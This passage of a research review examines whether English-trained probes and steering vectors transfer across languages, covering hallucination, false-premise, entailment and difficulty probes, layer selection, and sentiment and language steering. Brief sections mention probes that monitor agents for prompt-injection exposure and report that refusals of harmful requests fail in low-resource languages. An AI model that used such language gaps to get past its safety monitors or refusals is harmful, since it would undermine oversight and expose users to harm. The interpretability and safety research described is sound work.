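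Native probes often succeeded outside English, and those that did averaged about 61% accuracy, compared with about 67% in English. English-trained probes succeeded less often than native ones in all five models. The drop was marginal in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B but drastic in Qwen3-4B and in OLMo-7B, whose developers didn't set out to make it multilingual. OLMo-7B therefore has some usable information about grammar in these languages that English-trained probes often fail to detect. Shifted scores could explain part of the drop, since success depends on accuracy at a fixed threshold. Li and Kim centred the activations before fitting, which should make this less likely.

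### Why some losses are small and others large

The best evidence is that the choice of model affects transfer, because two studies varied the model while keeping the rest of the test the same. Alansari and colleagues tested six models on the same Arabic questions and found transfer gaps from zero to 0.36. Li and Kim also found large differences between models on the same benchmarks. Model size doesn't explain these differences. Phi-4-mini, which Alansari and colleagues describe as compact, had the smallest gap of the six. Wang and colleagues found that the larger model in each family usually scored higher, but without native probes for comparison, this may only mean that larger models represent grammar better in every language.

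Within one model, English probes can transfer well in one test and poorly in another. Li and Kim's English grammar probes transferred poorly in Qwen3-4B. In the same model, Paganelli and colleagues found that an English probe for success on maths problems averaged an AUROC only 0.03 below that of native probes. The two tests differ in property, languages, metric and layer. Li and Kim read only the last layer, where activations are less alike across languages. Wang and colleagues, who mostly got their best results in the middle layers, reported more transfer.

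No study here measures several properties in the same model, languages and layer, so it is too early to say that, for example, probes for high-stakes conversations transfer better than probes for grammar. They plausibly would, because a conversation about a medical emergency has much the same content in Indonesian as in English, while grammatical rules differ between languages. But the Indonesian result could equally be due to the models or the translated test data.

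The target language probably matters, but its effect is hard to measure from raw scores alone. Alvi and colleagues' scores fall from French to Bangla to Amharic, but the same pattern could appear if the highest achievable score fell across those languages. The grammar scores don't follow relatedness to English very closely, since Gemma-2-9B did as well in Japanese as in Italian and better than in Russian.

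F1 scores can hide or exaggerate a detector's failure to transfer between languages. When Alansari and colleagues tested Silma's English-trained hallucination detector on Arabic, its F1 was 0.77, only 0.05 below that of the Arabic-trained detector, but its AUROC was 0.43, below the chance level of 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Most of the answers were hallucinations, so a detector that flagged nearly everything would get a high F1. For Qwen2.5, F1 exaggerated the failure. The Arabic-trained detector had an F1 of 0.14 on English, against 0.57 for the English-trained one, while AUROC fell only from 0.70 to 0.60. A badly placed threshold probably caused much of the drop in F1.

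Changing the dataset can reduce a probe's performance as much as changing the language. In ALLaM, a detector trained on HalluScore, which is also in Arabic, had an AUROC of 0.44 on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions, compared with 0.65 for a detector trained on those questions. Garg gives a more extreme example in English, using published truth probes for Llama-2. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested on statements that one number is smaller, had an accuracy of 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A classifier that used only the wording got every answer wrong, presumably because the order of numbers that makes a "larger" statement true makes a "smaller" statement false.

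Probes trained on both kinds of comparison scored 0.97 in both models on quite different statements, about Spanish–English translation. A probe trained on only one kind could rely on a cue tied to that wording. Probes in a multilingual test can also rely on such cues, so a researcher whose English probe fails in Arabic should check whether it also fails on new English data before blaming the language.

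## How transfer changes from layer to layer

Researchers choose which layer's activations a probe reads. This choice can change the probe's performance in other languages far more than in English, which may be one reason why some papers report a small drop in performance across languages and others a large one.

### Questions with false premises

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested transfer at every layer, using probes that detect questions with a false assumption. A model that answers such a question without correcting the assumption has to make something up. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, while "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" has a true one. Asking how many children Leonardo DiCaprio has makes no false assumption, because the answer can be zero, but asking the age of his second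 child assumes that he has one.

The questions came from FreshQA, an English benchmark. GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. At each layer, Xiao and colleagues fitted one linear probe per language to the activation at the question's last token, then tested it on all eight languages. That gives 64 accuracy scores per layer, eight of them from native probes, meaning probes tested on the language they were fitted on. The team did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters.

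In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, average transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Much of the improvement can happen within a few layers. In a smaller test with English, Thai and Chinese, transferred probes averaged 53.1% at layer 4, 66.3% at layer 5 and 86.0% at layer 18. Transfer peaked in the middle layers of Llama and somewhat later in Qwen, then fell near the output.

Xiao and colleagues take this curve as support for the three-stage account. The account also fits the shift towards English and back that Lim and colleagues saw in models' intermediate answers. The late fall can change with training, though. After Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to translate questions from Khmer to Thai or from Lao to English, accuracy in its upper layers rose by more than 10%, and the gain extended to languages outside the training pair.

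### Layer 3 and layer 19

Several of the transfer scores at layer 3 are close to 75% or 25%, which may mean that those probes give nearly every question the same answer. Judging from the paper's figures, about 147 of roughly 600 questions have a false premise. A probe would therefore score about 75% by calling every premise true and about 25% by calling every premise false.

A language offset could produce both numbers by pushing every score to one side of the threshold, as in the Dutch example. The same offset between two languages could then produce 75% transfer one way and 25% the other, although neither probe is better. The accuracy scores can't show whether the layer-3 probes had the wrong direction or only the wrong threshold. An offset probably explains part of the problem, since Xiao and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by shifting one language's mean activation to match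 another's.

At layer 19, transfer to Khmer was still the weakest for probes from every language. The accuracies for English and Khmer were:

| Probe trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89% | 79% |
| Khmer | 80% | 81% |

The English probe lost 10 points when it moved to Khmer, but the probe trained on Khmer scored only 81%, so the transfer gap is 2 points. Each run had about 120 test questions, so this gap amounts to two or three questions. Both probes scored only a few points above the 75% that a constant answer would get. Part of the difficulty seems to be that the model is weak in Khmer. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B handled 31% of the false-premise questions correctly in English, 8% in Khmer and under 1% in Lao when it had no hint that the premise might be false.

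Xiao and colleagues also built a balanced version of the dataset, in which annotators paired each question with one that had the opposite premise. On this harder set, the best average accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B was about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes therefore detect something about premises, but the 89% accuracy on the unbalanced set is too high an estimate of how well they do it.

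### The claim that low-resource languages transfer better

Xiao and colleagues report that probes transfer well from low-resource to high-resource languages, but not the reverse. The Khmer probe lost only 1 point when applied to English, while the English probe lost 10 points when applied to Khmer. But after transfer, the two probes had almost the same accuracy, 80% for the Khmer probe and 79% for the English one. Their losses differed almost entirely because the English probe scored 8 points higher than the Khmer probe when each was tested in its own language.

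The larger transfer gap was in the opposite direction, from Khmer to English. The Khmer probe was 9 points behind the native probe in English, while the English probe was only 2 points behind the native probe in Khmer. Monitoring with the other language's probe would therefore work less well in English than in Khmer, relative to the native probe.

A weaker version of the claim may still hold. The Khmer probe's performance barely changed on English, so it probably didn't depend much on cues specific to Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that English activations carry more detail irrelevant to the task, which an English probe may wrongly learn to use. As evidence, they report a participation ratio (roughly the number of directions that hold most of the variation) of 26.3 for English and 15.9 for Khmer. They also found that, after a linear mapping between the languages, Khmer-trained probes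 did better on other languages than on Khmer. That could be because premises are easier to detect in those languages, as the native scores suggest.

As Rahbar argues, a transfer score can be interpreted only if the probe works in its own language. The Khmer probe narrowly passes this test. A probe that mostly gave the majority answer would also have steady accuracy across languages and layers, even if it had found nothing the languages share.

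Other studies don't show a consistent advantage for low-resource languages. Wang and colleagues' grammaticality probes transferred best from English, though the English probe also had better training data. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests English and Chinese probes in Qwen3-8B that detect whether an AI agent has read material containing hidden malicious instructions. Chinese-trained probes did better on English than English-trained probes did on Chinese at 31 of 36 layers. Neither language is low-resource, so transfer can be uneven for other reasons. The agent's behaviour also varied between the two languages, which may account for some of the difference.

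At layer 25 of that model, both probes worked well on the other language. The English probe had an AUROC of 0.940 on Chinese, against 0.976 for the Chinese probe, and the Chinese probe had 0.953 on English, against 0.975 for the English probe. Layers 23 to 26 gave the best transfer for the two directions combined. But English-to-Chinese transfer on its own peaked at layer 2, which the three-stage account would not predict. A probe that early may be responding to a superficial feature that the English and Chinese records share, such as their formatting.

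### Entailment in four languages

*Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, examined a property for which the native scores are closer together. Given two sentences, a probe had to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress" follows from "A woman is wearing an Egyptian hat on her head". The thesis used the same 9,840 sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. It tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers filtered its training text to keep only English, and Tiny Aya Global, which had training data in all four languages.

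Native probes at the final layer had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.90 in Olmo and between 0.85 and 0.88 in Aya. Olmo's range includes Japanese, although the model's own answers in Japanese had an F1 of only 0.17. The thesis compared each probe with a control probe, trained on arbitrary labels that depended on the first noun in each pair. Up to about layer 10, the control probes did better. Poor transfer from these layers is therefore weak evidence about whether languages share a representation of entailment, because there is little sign of one in them.

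In Olmo, transfer was weakest in the early layers and generally strongest in the middle ones. Probes mostly transferred well between English, Spanish and Dutch, except from English to Dutch. Probes trained on Japanese worked reasonably well on the other languages in the middle layers, but those trained on the other languages did poorly on Japanese at every layer.

The native Japanese and Dutch probes were equally good at the final layer, so a low native score doesn't explain this asymmetry. Ramos Fernandez suggests that the three languages in Latin script share surface cues that Japanese lacks, so a Japanese probe would have to rely on more general ones. The labels may also be a cause, because annotators had relabelled the Japanese pairs and about 13% of the labels differ from the English ones. When Ramos Fernandez trained the Olmo probes on the original labels instead, Japanese transferred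 less well to the other languages.

In Aya, direct transfer scores varied erratically from layer to layer and were often lower than the score for always giving the same answer. Two passes of retraining on labelled examples in the target language raised the scores substantially but hardly changed the probes. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 for identical directions, never fell below 0.998. A large language offset could explain this, because turning a probe very slightly can cancel a large shift in its outputs. If that is right, Aya's probes already had nearly the right direction, and the offset was the main cause of the poor direct transfer scores.

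The thesis also compared the weights of probes trained independently in different languages, which avoids most of the threshold problem. In both models, the weights were most alike in the middle of the network, where cosine similarity reached 0.7 to 0.8 among English, Spanish and Dutch, and about 0.6 for pairs involving Japanese. Japanese remained the outlier in Aya, whose training data contained about as much Japanese as Spanish or Dutch.

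The control probes in Olmo never had a similarity above 0.2, so not just any set of labels would produce the match, but it may not be specific to entailment. All the probes learned from translations of the same sentences, and Ramos Fernandez acknowledges that their weights could be alike because the model represents the meaning of those sentences similarly across languages in general. Training on different sentence pairs in each language would be a stricter test.

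### Choosing a layer for other languages

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and keep the one with the best English score, but that layer may be a poor choice for other languages. The AUROC scores below are invented examples for a truth probe in a 32-layer model.

| Layer | English probe on English | English probe on Thai | Native probe on Thai | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
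| 16 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 28 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

A researcher who compares only English scores picks layer 28, which scores 0.02 higher than layer 16 in English but 0.12 lower in Thai. They might then report that truth probes transfer badly to Thai, when a probe from layer 16 would have done fairly well. Picking the layer with the smallest transfer gap is even worse, since that selects layer 4, where the gap is small only because neither probe works. The column to use is the English probe's score on Thai, which is highest at layer 16.

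Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, measured how much this mistake worsens a probe's predictions. They took about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, translated them into 20 other languages and trained linear probes to predict how hard people had found each problem. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right. Like AUROC, it doesn't change if a constant is added to every prediction. The last two columns give the average loss in this correlation from choosing the layer for the wrong purpose.

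| Model | Average best layer, same language | Average best layer, transfer | Transfer lost at the best same-language layer | Same-language score lost at the best transfer layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 15.7 | 0.177 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 9.1 | 0.192 | 0.010 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.1 | 6.1 | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.114 | 0.015 |

In every model, the layer that was best for transfer worked almost as well as any other within one language, but the layer that was best within one language transferred much worse. At the best layer for each pair of languages, transfer in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.783, close to the 0.822 of native probes. Civelli and colleagues picked the best layers using the test problems, which slightly inflates the transfer scores, but losses above 0.1 on 1,000 problems are too large to be due to chance.

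They conclude that the model first estimates difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on language, then adapts that estimate to each language. The early peak may have a simpler cause, since numbers and formulas stay the same in translation. A probe could learn that long expressions tend to come from hard problems, and this would work in any of the 21 languages.

The best layer also depends on what the probe detects, so a rule such as "use the middle layer" is only a starting point. In Qwen3-8B, the difficulty probe transferred best around layer 9 on average, while the prompt-injection probes transferred best in both directions at layers 23 to 26.

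Choosing which tokens to read carries a similar risk. When Xiao and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole question instead of using the last token, native accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.1%, but transfer accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.5%. A researcher testing only in English would have had little reason to prefer either method.

The choice of layer may partly explain why grammaticality probes transfer weakly across languages. Wang and colleagues chose their layer using only English data, and Li and Kim probed only the last layer.

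Choosing a layer by transfer requires labelled examples in at least one language other than English. If there are none in the target language, a researcher can choose the layer using other languages, though the choice is more likely to carry over between related languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) identifies, for each language, the layers of two Llama-3 models that help most in matching the model's confidence to its accuracy. These layers overlapped for Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, but much less for distant languages, so a layer chosen on Spanish may be a poor choice for Khmer.

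The final test needs texts that were not used to choose the layer. If the probe will monitor many languages, its lowest score among the validation languages matters as well as its average.

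## What English steering vectors do in other languages

English steering vectors often change what a model does in other languages. In one study they worked better than vectors built from the language of the prompt. They tend to work worst in low-resource languages, but it's often unclear whether the English vector is the cause, because few studies also test a vector built from the target language.

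### Steering towards a topic

Schut and colleagues chose 72 target words, such as "animal", and wrote ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each word in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They used the example sentences to compute a steering vector for each word in each language. They then added a vector while a model continued a prompt, and counted the continuation as a success if it contained the target word and was coherent and not repetitive.

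English vectors generally worked best, even on prompts in the other four languages, where they beat vectors from the prompt's own language. The transfer gap was therefore negative, unlike in the Bengali test of figurative language with Ministral-3-8B. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose content words in a space close to English. They argue that vectors from all five languages should work about equally well if the space were language-neutral.

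This argument assumes that the vectors estimate the model's representation of each word equally well, which they may not. A model trained mostly on English may represent "animal" more consistently in English sentences than in Mandarin ones, so averaging over ten English sentences would give a less noisy vector. The English vector would then be the best estimate of a direction that all five languages share. English vectors may also be longer, and so change the model's activations more at the same setting.

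### Judging whether an argument is valid

In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) tested English steering in nine other languages, three of them low-resource, but did not compare it with vectors from those languages. The models had to classify syllogisms as valid or invalid. Language models often mistake plausibility for validity, so they may reject "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, therefore penguins can fly", which is valid but has a false conclusion. GPT-4 translated the syllogisms from English, and the team checked the translations by translating them back. The accuracy scores weight valid and invalid arguments equally, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

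Their simplest method combines a probe with a steering vector. They averaged the activations for English syllogisms that the model had judged correctly, which gave one average for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. For a new argument, a linear probe trained on English predicts the class c, and the method then moves the activation x towards the average C for that class:

x ← x + α(C_c − x)

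The team set α to 1, so x cancels out and only the English average remains. The model's answer then depends mostly on whether the English probe predicted the right class.

The paper's headline gain of up to 36% is a relative increase. It comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose reported average accuracy over all ten languages, including English, rose from 58.87% to 80.34%, or about 21 percentage points. Averaging the scores for the nine other languages gives a similar rise, from 57.7% to 79.6%. The table shows accuracy before and after steering, in percent.

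| Language | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78 → 97 | 73 → 90 | 64 → 92 | 59 → 87 |
| German | 64 → 90 | 67 → 90 | 61 → 81 | 57 → 86 |
| Spanish | 65 → 91 | 72 → 92 | 60 → 85 | 54 → 85 |
| French | 67 → 90 | 69 → 91 | 63 → 86 | 58 → 88 |
| Italian | 64 → 89 | 70 → 91 | 60 → 74 | 61 → 83 |
| Russian | 62 → 84 | 68 → 84 | 59 → 74 | 60 → 82 |
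| Chinese | 66 → 89 | 66 → 81 | 59 → 74 | 55 → 82 |
| Bengali | 64 → 78 | 67 → 73 | 61 → 57 | 59 → 70 |
| Telugu | 71 → 73 | 64 → 73 | 59 → 50 | 63 → 74 |
| Swahili | 63 → 68 | 64 → 67 | 56 → 63 | 53 → 66 |

Accuracy rose by 14 to 31 points in the five European languages and Chinese. In Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, the change ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 14. Accuracy didn't always rise in the languages a model was built for. In EuroLLM-9B, which was built mainly for European languages, it fell by 6 points in Italian and rose by only 4.5 points on average across all ten languages.

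Mistral's drop in Telugu looks like a threshold problem. After steering, its accuracy was 49.6%, and its score on the paper's bias measure was almost exactly what it would be if the model gave every argument the same verdict. The English probe probably put nearly all the Telugu activations on one side of its threshold, so the method moved nearly all of them to the same average.

Maraia and colleagues also measured the probe and the steering separately. In the four models in the table, the probe's accuracy was 92 to 97% in English and averaged 81 to 92% in the other languages. When the probe was right, the steered model answered correctly at least 97% of the time outside English. These figures suggest that the probe transferred less well than the steering, but they don't quite fit the overall results. For Gemma-2-9B, they imply an accuracy of about 89% outside English, compared with the reported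 82%.

The paper's explanation for why more complex steering failed has a similar problem. A small neural network, trained on English, learned to convert the activation for a concrete argument into the activation for its abstract form, such as "all X are Y". Maraia and colleagues report that in Mistral, the network's output gave the correct answer outside English in only 48% of the cases where the probe was right, which they attribute to overfitting. But the probe was right 81% of the time, so overall accuracy could be at most 58%, but they report 69%. The reported 69% is only about 2 points below the simple method, so the evidence that complex steering transfers much worse in Mistral is weaker than it looks.

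The team checked for side effects by steering the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The simple method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only about 2%. The results by language cover English, Chinese and the five European languages, but not the three languages where steering worked least well.

### Positive and negative sentiment

Researchers usually build a sentiment vector from labelled sentences, which most languages lack. Laurent and colleagues used word lists instead. They started with a lexicon in which people had rated English words from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and kept only words rated above 0.8 or below 0.2. They built an English vector by contrasting the positive words with the negative ones. They built a multilingual vector the same way from a pooled list in 11 languages, which they made by machine-translating the English words and keeping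 the English ratings.

Three small models then continued 1,000 neutral prompts in each language, once steered towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. A continuation counted as a success if it was in the language of the prompt and GPT-4.1 judged it to have the intended sentiment. Each cell below gives the success rate in percent, with the English vector first and the multilingual one second.

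| Language | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 / 94.3 | 44.5 / 45.1 | 66.4 / 65.8 |
| Chinese | 86.8 / 86.2 | 53.4 / 48.0 | 34.3 / 33.1 |
| Basque | 54.7 / 60.7 | 9.2 / 12.2 | 19.6 / 20.4 |
| Hausa | 54.6 / 58.9 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.8 / 37.9 | 10.2 / 9.8 | 4.7 / 4.2 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 / 27.2 | 4.7 / 5.7 | 7.5 / 5.9 |

Laurent and colleagues discuss three of these results in detail. In Gemma, the multilingual vector beat the English one by 4.3 points in Hausa, but the two were practically equal in Javanese. In Qwen, neither vector worked in Hausa, which they call a floor effect. All three results compare two steered models, so the tie in Javanese means only that the two vectors did about equally well, not that steering had no effect there.

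Gemma succeeds less often in Javanese than in Hausa, mostly because fewer of its continuations stay in the language of the prompt. With the English vector, 90% of its continuations of Hausa prompts were in Hausa, but only 66% of its continuations of Javanese prompts were in Javanese. The shares with the intended sentiment were similar, at 61% for Hausa and 63% for Javanese. You would need to know how often Gemma leaves Javanese without steering to tell whether steering made this more common. Qwen fails in Hausa mainly because its continuations rarely have the intended sentiment. With the English vector, only 5% did, although 62% stayed in Hausa.

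A small control experiment shows that, at least in Gemma, the effect in Hausa depends on where the vector is applied. The team used a classifier to choose which entries of the residual stream to steer. On 100 Hausa tests, the multilingual vector gave the intended sentiment 66% of the time at the chosen entries. The rate fell to 17% when the team steered an equal number of random entries in the same layers, and to 3% when they also picked the layers at random.

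### What a multilingual word list adds

Pooling languages helps partly because it produces a shorter vector, which is less likely to make the output incoherent. Laurent and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and direction using Gemma in Hausa. Shrinking the English vector to the multilingual vector's length, and applying it at the same strength, raised the success rate from 54.6% to 56.1%. Steering the layers and entries chosen for the multilingual vector brought it to 56.5%. The multilingual vector reached 58.9%, so the change in direction accounts for about 2.4 of the 4.3 points. The multilingual vector's advantage over this adjusted English vector was statistically significant for sentiment alone, but not for the success rate.

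The multilingual vector's benefit is modest in the other languages too. Over the three low-resource languages combined, it gained 2 points in Gemma and made no significant difference in Qwen or Llama. It did slightly better in the middle group (Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque), gaining 1.4 to 2.5 points depending on the model. In Qwen, it did 5.4 points worse than the English vector in Chinese, perhaps because Qwen specialises in Chinese and pooling dilutes what it has learned.

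Differences of less than a point in the table mean little. For each cell, the team tried three sets of layers and reported the best success rate, which slightly inflates the results. The sentiment judge was also less reliable in Javanese, where a native speaker agreed with 78% of its labels, compared with 97% in English. The team never steered with a vector made from Javanese or Hausa words alone, so the results don't show how much better a native vector would work.

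### Steering English prompts towards other languages' answers

Some questions, such as the nationality of a person with two citizenships, have several acceptable answers, and a model may favour a different one depending on the language of the question. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B such questions in English and used steering vectors to try to make it answer as it does in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. To build the vectors, Manev wrote English multiple-choice prompts containing the answer the model favoured in English and the one it favoured in the target language, and contrasted the activations for the two. The vectors therefore come from English text, although the model's answers in the other language determined which pairs to use.

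Manev measured how far the English answers were from the target-language answers on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). With the set of pairs that gave the clearest results, steering reduced the distance from 0.583 to 0.504 for Bulgarian, from 0.524 to 0.436 for German and from 0.466 to 0.436 for Spanish. The change for Spanish was not statistically significant. Telling the model to take the perspective of someone from the target culture reduced the distance more than steering did, to 0.490 for Bulgarian, 0.396 for German and 0.411 for Spanish.

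Steering also changed answers that needed no correction. On ordinary facts, one Bulgarian vector made answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, and the corresponding Spanish vector made them worse for 234 and better for 58. The vectors didn't change the model's perspective more broadly, either. In everyday scenarios with one culturally English option and one from the target culture, the model chose the target culture's option 32.7% of the time without steering, 33.3% with it and 86.0% with the prompt. Manev had tuned each vector's layer and strength on the questions about facts, so a narrow effect isn't surprising.

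### Why reading and steering can fail separately

A steering vector can work in a language where a probe that uses nearly the same direction fails. As in the earlier Dutch example, a language offset can put every statement on the wrong side of the probe's threshold. Steering has no threshold, since it adds γv to the activation whatever the offset is. If the later layers respond similarly to that addition in both languages, the behaviour changes about as much as in English. Adding the English truth vector could still make the model more likely to answer "yes" in Dutch.

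Increasing the steering strength γ can also compensate for a direction that is partly wrong. Suppose an English vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the best direction for Thai. Its component along the Thai direction is 0.5, and doubling γ raises this to 1. Doubling γ also raises the perpendicular component from 0.87 to 1.73, which may make the text incoherent. Doubling a probe's weight vector w doesn't change how it ranks the statements, because the signal and the noise both double.

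A probe can work in a language where steering fails, because it needs only a difference in the activations, whether or not the model acts on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) report in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models that refuse harmful requests in English fail to refuse them in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. Yet across three models and 23 languages, a direction found in high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well in low-resource languages. Existing steering methods that adapt to each prompt also failed to transfer. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* proposes a more forceful remedy, which holds the English refusal direction in place while the model answers in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala or Hausa.

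Steering, unlike probing, also depends on the model's ability to write the language. In Llama-3.2-3B, Laurent and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.968 between the English and Javanese sentiment vectors, averaged over all layers. Yet steering with the English vector succeeded on only 4.7% of Javanese prompts. About a third of the continuations had the intended sentiment, but only 30% were in Javanese.

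## Language identity inside an English steering vector

An English steering vector may push the model towards English as well as towards the intended sentiment, which could be one reason so few of Llama-3.2-3B's steered Javanese continuations were in Javanese. Whether a vector does this depends largely on how the researcher chose the contrast pairs.

### What cancels in the subtraction

Suppose that the mean activation for each half of a set of English contrast pairs is the sum of three parts. One part represents the property in every language (a₊ or a₋), another is common to all English text (e), and the last represents whatever accompanies the property only in English (s₊ or s₋). The steering vector is then

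v = (a₊ + e + s₊) − (a₋ + e + s₋) = (a₊ − a₋) + (s₊ − s₋)

The constant e cancels, so the vector doesn't contain English as such, however strongly each activation encodes it. Besides the shared property, the vector still contains s₊ − s₋, which includes the particular English words the model is about to produce. If the model predicts "wonderful" after positive sentences and "terrible" after negative ones, v points towards the first word and away from the second. Ignoring the final normalisation, adding γv at the last layer changes the score of a token t by γ(uₜ·v), where uₜ is that token's row in the unembedding. "Wonderful" therefore becomes more likely after a Thai prompt and "terrible" less likely. The vector doesn't push the model towards English in general, but one English word might be enough for the model to continue in English.

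In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of an activation measures truth and the second measures English. True English statements average (2, 5) and false ones (−2, 5), while true Thai statements average (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0). Subtracting the false English average from the true one gives the steering vector v = (4, 0). Adding v to a false Thai statement at (−2, 0) moves it to (2, 0), the average for true Thai statements. If true English statements also make particular English words more likely, their average might be (2, 6). The vector is then (4, 1), and the Thai statement ends up at (2, 1), still much closer to Thai than to English.

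The result changes if the two halves contain different proportions of English. Suppose the true statements are all English, averaging (2, 5) again, but half of the false ones are Thai. The false average is then (−2, 2.5), so v is (4, 2.5), and adding it moves the false Thai statement to a point halfway between the languages. If all the false statements are Thai, v is (4, 5) and the Thai statement ends up among the true English ones. In general, if English makes up a share p₊ of the true half and p₋ of the false half, and the rest is Thai, the language part of v is (p₊ − p₋)e, where e is now the offset from Thai to English. A researcher could build such a vector by accident, for example by taking harmless requests from an English dataset and harmful ones from multilingual chat logs.

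### Vectors that change the output language

A language vector is the extreme case, in which the two halves have the same content in different languages. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* computes one from N pairs of parallel texts:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ in the target language − hᵢ in English)

Here hᵢ is the average activation over all the tokens of text i. The method adds v to a prompt that contains worked examples in English and a question in another language, usually at a layer, strength and position chosen separately for each language. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on the MGSM maths problems rose from 61.0% to 65.9% over 12 languages. Accuracy was 63.6% with the vector from the most similar other language and 62.1% with the vector from the most distant one, which was no better than a random vector. Vectors for related languages also cluster together, so the offset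 from English seems to contain information about the particular language.

Those tests measured accuracy, but a language offset can also change the language of the output. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer ran translation experiments in which each prompt ends with the name of the output language. They averaged the last token's activation over prompts asking for English, subtracted the average over prompts asking for another language, and added the difference at that one token in one layer of Gemma-3-4B. At the layer where the effect set in, this and similar interventions produced English in 76 to 97% of outputs, compared with at most 5% without them. Replacing the activation with one from an unrelated sentence worked equally well, so the switch didn't depend on the content. They saw a similar switch in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Switching between closely related languages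 was much harder. Even replacing the whole activation moved at most 12% of outputs from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests control of output language more widely, with 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. A method has to make the model answer questions from any of these languages in a chosen one. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answers are in the chosen language and how relevant they are, so a method that produces the right language but irrelevant answers scores low.

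On Llama-3.1-8B, difference-of-means vectors scored 84.5 on average, compared with about 67 for asking for the language in the prompt. The vectors scored 95.9 for English, 97.6 for Chinese and 91.2 for Thai, but only 49.8 for Swahili, 15.6 for Maltese and 8.5 for Tibetan. Directions taken from linear probes averaged 48.6, and difference-of-means vectors built from SAE features averaged 42.3. The model therefore responds readily to English contamination in a vector, but pushing it back towards Maltese may do little. Low steering strengths were enough in early layers, so the same amount of contamination may do more damage there.

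### Measured drift towards English

In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether steering changes the language of a model's answers. They steered two models with SAE features from English or Spanish while the models answered maths and psychology questions in languages such as Thai and Swahili. In 37 of 40 settings, the share of answers in the target language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

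This is a fairly demanding case because their vectors contrast two languages. They set each feature's strength to its average activation in correct English (or Spanish) answers minus its average in correct target-language answers, so the vectors could have included the full language offset. To prevent this, they kept only features that stood out in correct source-language answers and never in the matching wrong answers. They then dropped the half that recurred most often, to exclude general text features. The low drift suggests that the filter worked, but it may also reflect weak steering, since accuracy rose by less than 6 points in every setting.

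Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, found more drift when they steered Gemma-2-9B towards or away from informal language. About 90% of the steered completions stayed in the target language, and most of the rest switched to English. Their main set of features responded to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian, so an English-specific component does not obviously explain the switches.

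A steered model may switch to English simply because models tend to do so when their activations are disturbed. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) maps which activations lead a model to write in English, Chinese or Greek script. English occupied the largest region in the slices examined, which passed through activations from only six Wikipedia documents. If the rest of the space is similar, a large push in an arbitrary direction will produce English more often than Greek. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also notes that multilingual models often default to English or another high-resource language. A switch to English is therefore weak evidence that the steering vector contains language identity, unless random vectors of the same length cause fewer switches.

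Neither Song and colleagues nor Kialy and colleagues measured drift for the most common kind of vector, a plain difference of means between English texts. Laurent and colleagues used such a vector, but without the unsteered rates, we can't tell how much drift it caused. Schut and colleagues used a second vector, with twice the weight of the topic vector, to set the output language. So the success of their English topic vectors in other languages doesn't show how those vectors alone would affect the output language.

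### Shared and language-specific parts of a vector

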